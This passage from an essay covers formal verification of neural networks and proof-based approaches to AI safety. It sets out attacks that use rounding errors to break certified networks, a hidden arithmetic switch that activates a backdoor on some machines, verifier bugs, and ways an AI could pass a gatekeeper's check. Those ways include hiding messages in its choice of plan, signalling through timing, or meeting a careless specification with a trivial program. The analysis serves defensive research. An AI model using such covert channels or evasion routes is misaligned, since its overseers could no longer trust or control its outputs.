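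Twelve years may be acceptable for a theorem that will never change, but developers often replace a neural network within months. Formal proof is practical for networks only if most of the work can be reused for the next one, as it can with Immler's verified equation solver.

### Real numbers and machine numbers

Network verifiers have a particular problem with the third link. Most treat the network as a formula in real numbers, because their methods depend on ordinary algebra. CROWN, for example, cancels terms and merges layers, and a linear programming solver relies on weighted sums being exactly linear. Machine arithmetic rounds the result of each operation, so these algebraic properties don't strictly hold. Some solvers could in principle model the rounding exactly, but verifiers don't use them this way because it is too slow.

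The deployed network may also run in low precision. The format bfloat16, common in AI hardware, keeps only eight significant binary digits. Just above 256 it can store only even numbers, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. A program that adds up a thousand ones one at a time therefore gets stuck at 256, but if it first forms ten subtotals of 100 and then adds those, it gets exactly 1,000. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes such errors much smaller but doesn't remove them.

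The result therefore depends on the order of addition, which engineers don't always control. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many small units, and the way it combines their subtotals can depend on the software library or even on timing. The same weights can give slightly different scores on different machines, and sometimes between runs on the same machine.

### Attacks that use rounding errors

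Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to break networks that a verifier had certified. They trained two small classifiers, one for digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs, and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. Their attack has three steps:

1. Darken a certified image until the verifier only just certifies it. Reducing the brightness factor by another ten-millionth would make the proof fail.
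2. Use the verifier to find the permitted image on which the correct label's lead over the others is smallest. This lead is now almost zero.
3. Make random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixels until rounding errors turn the lead negative.

The final image is within the permitted distance, so the verifier's result rules it out. Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from each set with five standard methods of computing the network's convolutional layers.

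| How the layers are computed | Digits broken (of 32) | Photographs broken (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. It worked best against the Winograd method, which rearranges the calculation to save time but has larger rounding errors.

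Such images are unlikely to turn up by accident. The largest lead the random search overturned was 0.00032, and most images have a much larger lead. Less precise verifiers are also partly protected by accident. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove anything about such borderline images.

That protection disappears if the attacker can also design the network. Jia and Rinard built one with a neuron whose input, in exact arithmetic, can reach zero but never exceed it. CROWN correctly proves that this neuron always outputs zero, and concludes that the network's answer never changes. Rounding on a real machine can push the input slightly above zero, which changes the answer if the neuron's output exceeds a rival score of 0.0000001. Further layers can magnify both scores until they look normal. Jia and Rinard reject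 the obvious fix of verifying a slightly larger region than necessary, because a network can be designed to amplify any rounding error, however small.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues also exploited rounding errors in a complete verifier's solver to build networks whose actual robustness differs from what the verifier computes.

A verifier with perfect arithmetic could still be misled about the deployed network. Consider the sum

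100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000.

The exact value of 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 is 1. In single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, a machine that adds from left to right gets 0, because 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. A machine that combines the two large numbers first gets 1. Someone could use this sum as a switch that activates a hidden part of a network when the result is 0. A verifier that uses exact real arithmetic would correctly prove that the switch stays off in the formula. Tests on a machine that combines the large numbers first would find nothing wrong, but the hidden part would run every time on a machine that adds from left to right.

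This matters most when a company accepts a network from an outside supplier because it passed a verifier's checks. If the company's own engineers trained the network in the usual way, ordinary bugs in the verifier are probably a greater risk.

### Bugs in verifiers

In 2023 a version of the solver Marabou reported proofs for every instance of the competition's vision transformer benchmark, and no tool found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of the way Marabou used an external solver.

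Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore made test problems whose answers they knew in advance. They trained 26 small networks toward two conflicting aims: giving wrong answers at chosen inputs and resisting attacks everywhere else. This produced 206 counterexamples that strong attacks could not find, even with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. In two networks they examined closely, the hidden counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network answered correctly, although the specifications allowed changes of 0.2 or 0.5.

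Three of the four verifiers tested reported some of these false properties as proved: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window across an image and outputs the average inside it. Both tools use the same library to compute bounds, and the library calculated them as if the window always moved by its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Its developers corrected the mistake after receiving the test cases.

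Since both tools had the same bug, their agreement was not independent evidence. The competition detects wrong proofs by comparing tools, which works poorly when the tools share code. Benchmarks with known counterexamples work better. Kaulen and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team itself proposed one for the 2025 competition. In 2026 that benchmark exposed the only wrong answer α,β-CROWN gave in the main track.

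### When is a counterexample real?

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but rounding makes borderline cases ambiguous. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it satisfied the conditions to within a fixed tolerance. Suppose the network computes 2x, the specification covers x from 0 to 1, and the property is that the output stays below 2.00005. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 a tool could submit x = 1.00005, just outside the range, where the output is 2.0001. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the rules could count both as correct.

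Ladner and colleagues describe a stricter rule for 2026. The input now has to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of standard software and look at the output:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that reported a proof loses points.
- If the output comes within 0.0001 of violating it, the tool still gets full points, but the result doesn't count against tools that reported a proof.

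The second case exists because a valid counterexample close to the boundary may give a slightly different output in the organisers' software than in the tool that found it. This case also allowed contradictory answers to the same cruise-control questions to stand.

The organisers call the rule a compromise. The reference software also rounds, so its output isn't the exact value that most verifiers analyse. If the exact output is just inside the limit and the reference output is just outside, a correct proof about the exact output will lose points. Using one fixed version of the software makes the decision repeatable, but another version could produce a different decision. These problems arise because the specification doesn't define which arithmetic the network uses, so there is no single right answer near the limit.

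### Making room for rounding

The standard remedy in rigorous numerics is outward rounding. A verifier needs it in two places, in its own calculations and in its model of the deployed network. For the second, a textbook bound covers every possible order of addition. If a machine adds n products, the error is at most about

n × u × (the sum of the sizes of the products),

where u is the largest relative error in one operation. In single precision, u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For 1,000 products whose sizes add up to 100, the error is at most about 0.006, which many proofs could tolerate. If a machine did the whole sum in bfloat16, where u is about 0.004, n × u would be about 4, and the bound would be useless.

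A few verifiers based on zonotopes and DeepPoly already include rounding errors of this kind. Their results hold for networks that compute the sums directly, but the Winograd method and lower-precision chips each need a separate analysis. Jia and Rinard therefore ask developers of such verifiers to state which implementations their proofs cover. A verifier could avoid rounding errors by using exact fractions throughout, but its proof would then apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that offers this.

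They also suggest changing the network so that every machine gets the same answer. If all weights are multiples of one fixed step and all activations are multiples of another, every exact sum is a multiple of the product of the two steps. Suppose this product is 0.01 and rounding errors never exceed 0.004. If the computed result is 3.1437, the exact value must be 3.14, so rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. However, such networks can be harder to train and verify. In an extreme case, no tool could prove a single property of the traffic-sign networks.

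### Certificates for a small checker

Outward rounding doesn't protect against a bug like the one in the pooling layer. A proof-producing verifier reduces this risk by writing a certificate for each answer, and a separate, much simpler program can check that certificate.

For branch and bound, a certificate could list every split and, for each final case, the slopes and multipliers that gave the bound. The checker confirms that the cases cover all the inputs, that every slope is between 0 and 1, and that no multiplier is negative. It then recomputes each bound once. Because it doesn't have to search, it can leave out the complicated strategies that make a verifier fast. A bug in those strategies then leads to a failed check instead of a false proof. However, the checker needs its own correct rule for every type of layer. If it reused the faulty pooling rule, it would accept the faulty proof.

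The certificate also grows with the number of cases, so a proof with a million cases needs a million entries. Zhou and colleagues also mention that existing proof-producing verifiers are tied to one particular base verifier and can't check the answers of most others.

### A network defined inside a proof assistant

Certificates leave the second link open, because the network checked may differ from the one in use. Engineers usually train a network in a framework such as PyTorch and export it to a file, from which the verifier reconstructs it. Some export tools record only the operations the network performed in one run. Preprocessing can also cause mismatches. If the deployed program divides every pixel by 0.25 before the network receives it, and the specification ignores this step, a proof for changes of 0.01 covers changes of only 0.0025 in the actual picture. The proof is then, in the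 words of *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026), "still a certificate, but not for the intended computation".

The system from George and colleagues defines the network inside the proof assistant Lean. Engineers write the definition in a style similar to PyTorch and use it to run the network, train it and prove things about it. Lean also rejects layers with mismatched dimensions, a common source of bugs. Outside programs can still search for bounds, but George and colleagues count a result as a guarantee only after Lean has checked it.

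The system works on small examples. A classifier of 8 by 8 digit images with a single linear layer labelled 349 of 360 unchanged test images correctly, and the system certified 318 of the 360 against changes of 0.02. On 30 properties of a larger digit network, the methods that run inside Lean proved six. An outside program with optimised slopes found bounds for 13, but these become guarantees only once Lean has replayed them. George and colleagues have not yet moved the full branch and bound search into Lean.

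Even the six proofs rest on an assumption about arithmetic, because the program that checked them used Lean's ordinary floating-point numbers. The processor handles these, and nothing about them can be proved in Lean. TorchLean also includes a model of single-precision arithmetic that specifies every bit, which makes it possible to prove results about rounding in Lean, but the model is extremely slow. In one test, a short search for counterexamples to a controller's stability took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds with the exact model, roughly 80,000 times as long.

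For this reason people often split the work. Duruisseaux and colleagues use TorchLean for the symbolic part of their Euler argument and compute the numerical bounds separately in Julia, much as Shavit and colleagues did for the water wave. The interval program that computes the bounds then stays in the trusted base.

To run large networks, TorchLean can call fast code for graphics processors, which is ordinary code outside Lean. George and colleagues state precisely what each routine should compute, and where they have only tested that it does so, they record this as an assumption. A proof about a network in Lean therefore applies to the network running on a chip only if these assumptions hold for that chip, its libraries and the order in which it adds numbers.

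## Does a proved property make an AI system safe?

Tucker proved that Lorenz's three equations have a strange attractor. His theorem establishes nothing certain about the weather, because the equations leave out almost everything that happens in the atmosphere. A proof about an AI system is likewise a proof about a model of that system. If it covers the consequences of the system's outputs, it also depends on a model of the system's surroundings.

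Whether the cruise-control proof ensures safety depends on how hard the car ahead brakes. In the benchmark, the leading car brakes so gently, at about 2 metres per second squared, that a following car could ignore the braking and still meet the specification. But real cars can brake at about 8 metres per second squared in an emergency. Braking that hard from 32 metres per second, the leading car would stop in four seconds after travelling 64 metres. A following car that stayed at 30 metres per second would travel 120 metres in that time, reducing the gap from 79 metres, the smallest allowed at the start, to 23. The cars would collide less than a second later. The proof would still be correct, because its model doesn't include hard braking.

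### The case for proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that the only way to guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) is to build it so that it provably meets human requirements. They distinguish between such an AI merely turning out to be safe and people having good reason to be highly confident that it is.

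Tests provide less confidence when someone is looking for the cases they missed. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results can also go out of date. If a self-driving car completes a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. For example, other drivers may drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

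Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory has since brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for engineering theory but weaker evidence for formal proof, because bridge engineers rely on inspections and on calculations with generous safety margins.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI meets the specification within the world model. Without a world model, a proof can only relate the AI's inputs to its outputs. For example, one property forbids the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu from answering "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and approaching.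 A guarantee that the two aircraft stay 100 feet apart also needs a model of how aircraft and pilots respond to the advice.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the levels.

| Part | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: a model verified as a sound simplification of physical laws |
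| Specification (0–7) | 1: human judges' intuitions | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 9: a proven limit on the probability of failure |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the verifier, the world model and the safety specification on separate scales, and holds that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. However, high levels on two of the scales don't make a guarantee useful. A proof of local robustness is at level 9 for the verifier and arguably at level 5, the highest, for the world model, because it concerns only the network and would hold in any possible world. It still provides little safety, because its specification covers so little.

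A guarantee in this framework can also allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A system that provably meets its specification in the model will then meet it in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.0001, this is 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. A controller that reads the state ten times a second takes 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes, so even a very accurate model may not give a strong guarantee for long. Someone also has to estimate ε, which is hardest for the rare events that a model is most likely to omit.

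### Objections about the world model

Nora Ammann, one of the 17 authors, replies to critics of the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025). One critic, Andrew Dickson, argues that proofs can at best concern "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. His example is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers used formal verification to show that its onboard software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land safely, or even that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer.

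Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spend the time working out directly what could go wrong and why.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to people who prefer testing, since they also have to assume that their tests resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues argue separately that an adequate model can be built. An AI could seriously endanger humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, they say, which suggests that the world is predictable enough to model. But an AI could cause that harm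 by predicting the results of only one plan, whereas a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might choose.

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be sound without being exact. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. A model of people can allow a set of possible behaviours and require the verifier to prove safety for all of them. VerticalCAS does this on a small scale, allowing three possible accelerations for the pilot every second.

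A model's limit on how hard the leading car can brake works like an enclosure in interval arithmetic, except that engineers have to support it with measurements, because no theorem can guarantee that a real car never brakes harder. A higher limit is safer to assume but makes the property harder to prove. If the leading car may brake at up to 8 metres per second squared, the following car has to stay further back, and a controller that passed the benchmark may no longer pass. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds says he thinks it is absurd to claim that sound models can be tight enough to be useful.

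### Three specifications for a DNA machine

Both sides discuss machines that make DNA to order, because a person or an AI could use one to produce a dangerous virus. The difficulty of a proof depends greatly on what the machine has to check.

Proving that the DNA is harmless to people is far out of reach. According to Ammann, Dickson argues that predicting a virus's effects would take a molecular simulation of the whole body. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that such a proof would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

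Ammann proposes the much easier test of whether any protein encoded by a virus could help it enter a human cell. A program would only have to model how pairs of proteins interact on a tiny patch of the cell's surface. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, which she accepts for the sake of caution. It would also miss other dangers, such as DNA that encodes a toxin but doesn't help a virus enter a cell. The specification that Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for such machines does include toxic substances.

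Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author, suggests that a biosafety board draw up a list of permitted sequences and that the machine be provably unable to make anything else. This version looks much more feasible because comparing a sequence with a list is simple, although the designers would also have to stop anyone from tampering with the machine. But the proof no longer involves any biology. The board decides what is safe, and if it lists a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine can make that sequence without violating its specification.

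### Which AI systems could have such guarantees?

Ammann concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. She also excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and expects the approach to work best where the science is well understood and the system isn't chaotic. Her examples include power grids and supply chains.

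This answers many of the technical objections but makes the approach less relevant to general-purpose AI. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but cite powerful AI in general to argue that they are needed. Ammann's partial answer is that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses. She also hopes that securing infrastructure would limit the damage an AI outside the scheme could do.

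Another commenter on her post asks what fraction of economically valuable work people could formally verify. Nobody in the discussion gives a figure, but the answer matters because companies compete. If one company's AI has to prove that each action is safe and another company's doesn't, the first will be slower and will have to turn down jobs when it can't find a proof. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that explicit, verifiable software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He adds that restricting AI to answering questions wouldn't be a stable solution, because anyone could build a loop that asks it for the best next action and carries out the answer.

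Omohundro, by contrast, argues that a complex system without a safety proof is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will probably find and exploit every weakness. His argument is plausible for software under attack, where a single bug can be enough for an attacker to succeed. It is less convincing as a general rule, since airliners became very safe mainly through testing, redundant parts and accident investigations.

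### Checking the plan instead of the AI

Omohundro and Ammann would both require the AI to supply a plan, program or small controller, together with a proof that it meets the specification. Neither proposes to verify a large model's weights, which both regard as impractical. A gatekeeper, a simple program between the AI and the outside world, checks the proof and blocks anything that fails. The AI does not have to be trusted as long as the checker is sound, as with the neural networks that found approximate solutions to equations.

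This avoids having to bound a transformer with billions of weights, and an AI could propose a controller that is small enough for existing tools to handle. It still needs a world model and a specification. If the AI supplied a proof for the cruise-control benchmark, the gatekeeper would accept a controller that collides when the car in front brakes hard.

A capable AI might also hide information, perhaps a message to another program, in a plan that passes the check. If a problem has 1,024 acceptable solutions, the choice among them can carry ten bits. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI could then only give the solution or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. Most practical problems have many acceptable solutions, however, so she also allows a looser limit on how much information the choice can carry. One commenter points out that the AI could still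 signal through the time it takes to answer.

### A verified guard

Sometimes an AI doesn't have time to write a proof before it acts. In a design called the black-box simplex architecture, an unverified controller normally runs the system, with a simpler, trusted one as a backup. Before each action, a guard checks whether the trusted controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If not, the trusted controller takes over.

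Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle, and the trusted controller simply brakes at 6 metres per second squared. From speed v, it needs v²/12 metres to stop, or about 33 metres at the current speed. The unverified controller proposes to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for one second. The guard calculates as follows:

1. During that second, the car would travel 21 metres and reach 22 metres per second.
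2. It would then need 22²/12, or about 40 metres, to stop.
3. The action is therefore acceptable only if the obstacle is more than about 61 metres away.

The guard allows the action at 70 metres but blocks it at 60, and the car then brakes with plenty of room. The guard never examines the network, so the network can be any size or design. The guard only has to predict one second of driving and the braking that would follow. Repeating the check before every action partly answers Dickson's objection that guarantees will cover only short periods.

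The guarantee depends on the assumed braking rate and the measured distance. On ice, the same car might brake at only 1 metre per second squared and need 200 metres to stop. If a camera fails to detect the obstacle, the guard won't intervene. Cameras usually rely on a neural network to recognise objects, and nobody can specify precisely which images contain an obstacle. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the safety of the whole car rather than the correctness of its vision. This makes the specification easier to write, but the proof still depends on assumptions about how often, and in what ways, the vision fails.

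They also recommend a monitor that compares observations with the world model while the system runs. If the car slows down less than the model predicts, the monitor can switch it to a more cautious mode. Hatfield-Dodds supports monitoring but argues that it would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That is a fair criticism of an unconditional guarantee, but a conditional guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, and a monitor can sometimes detect when they fail. The detection may come too late, because by the time braking reveals ice, the car has already started to skid.

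A guard also needs a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually brake and a chatbot can refuse to answer, but a person has to define when the chatbot should refuse. For an AI agent that sends emails or buys things, there may be no formula like v²/12 for how close the agent is to causing harm.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Aviation regulators already accept formal proofs. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has had a supplement on formal methods since 2011 that lets manufacturers use proofs in place of some tests. But the standard also calls for engineers to trace each part of a program to a requirement, and nobody can do this for an individual weight in a neural network.

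In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning that adds a process called learning assurance. Developers have to define the conditions in which a component will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the trained model generalises and remains stable when its inputs change slightly. Formal methods are one possible source of evidence about stability under the guidance. The agency had earlier explored their use with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on a network that predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts. One of the verification competition's benchmarks uses the same task.

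A robustness proof can therefore help a manufacturer meet one requirement, but it doesn't replace the evidence about data and operating conditions, which would reveal a gap between the model and the world. This guidance covers fairly limited uses of AI, so it is only modest evidence about how regulators should treat more general systems.

### ARIA's change of direction

The largest test of these ideas was meant to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that David Dalrymple set up at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. According to *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the original plan in early 2024 was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

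ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning that the approach needed, but it cancelled this part in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the necessary abilities would soon be developed anyway, and that ARIA would probably not have found a team worth funding. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

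The agency then dropped the planned second phase of projects on physical systems but let the projects already under way finish. In one of these, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, attributes the change to AI progress, which had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The agency had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than an open chat interface, but a gatekeeper can't protect anyone from an AI that people can use without it.

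Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. In her new plan, from May 2026, she judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme set aside £20 million for this, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds verified software, and £2 million to £3 million for a team that attacks it.

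The building teams work in eight-week periods and must state which attacks their proofs cover. The attacking team then tests each system, which is a sensible way to look for gaps between the proof and the real software. In early December 2026, ARIA's funding page for *Safeguarded AI* was still open to proposals and did not yet name the teams from the first round. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists continuing work on the theory, including certificates for systems that behave partly at random. The programme is due to end in 2027.

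This shows that the programme's founder and his successor came to see software as the place where proofs could help soonest. It is still unknown whether gatekeepers for physical systems work, because ARIA stopped before the large trials that would have tested them.

A program runs on a processor with documented instructions, so its surroundings are much easier to model than a road or a human body. About a decade ago, a programme at DARPA, the American military research agency, built formally verified software that withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. But the proofs took a great deal of human labour, which grew quickly with the size of the system. Even a model of a computer can leave something out. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

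### What cheap proofs change

AI has since made proofs much easier to find. In her 2025 reply to critics, Ammann noted that AI systems' success rate on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. By comparison, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took Hales and his team about twelve years.

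In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues treated an expert-level automated prover as something still to be built. For ordinary software, an AI can now write both the program and the proof, and a proof assistant can check the result without anyone reading millions of lines. This removes one of the main objections to proof-based safety, that the proofs would take too much work to produce.

People still have to read the statement that the AI proved. Mathematicians agreed long ago on what the Riemann hypothesis states, but there is no such agreement on what a safe AI system is. Ammann writes in the 2026 plan that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, so people need to audit these most carefully.

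Suppose we ask an AI for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that the output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification, so we also have to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. A car specification that only forbids collisions has a similar flaw, because a car that never moves satisfies it. Dalrymple argues, correctly, that a proof is harder to cheat than a set of tests, since it has to cover every case. But an AI that is good at finding proofs may also be good at finding the easiest program that a careless specification allows.

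AI can help with specifications too. Ammann suggests using it to find surprising consequences of a draft, such as the empty list, and to show people examples that two drafts treat differently. This should catch many mistakes, but someone still has to recognise that an example is wrong. In the 2026 plan, she lists as an open question how far people can rely on AI in this work. Even a perfect prover can't establish that the world model is accurate. It could derive every consequence of the assumption that cars brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared, but only measurements of real cars would reveal that the assumption is false.

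Better provers may also be of little help with large trained networks. If Gross and colleagues are right that there is often no short explanation of why a network's small errors cancel, there is often no short proof for an AI to find. The AI could instead replace part of the network with an ordinary program and prove properties of that program, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. This should work for a task such as calculating a stopping distance. It is much harder for recognising a pedestrian, because the proof would need a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, and nobody has written one.
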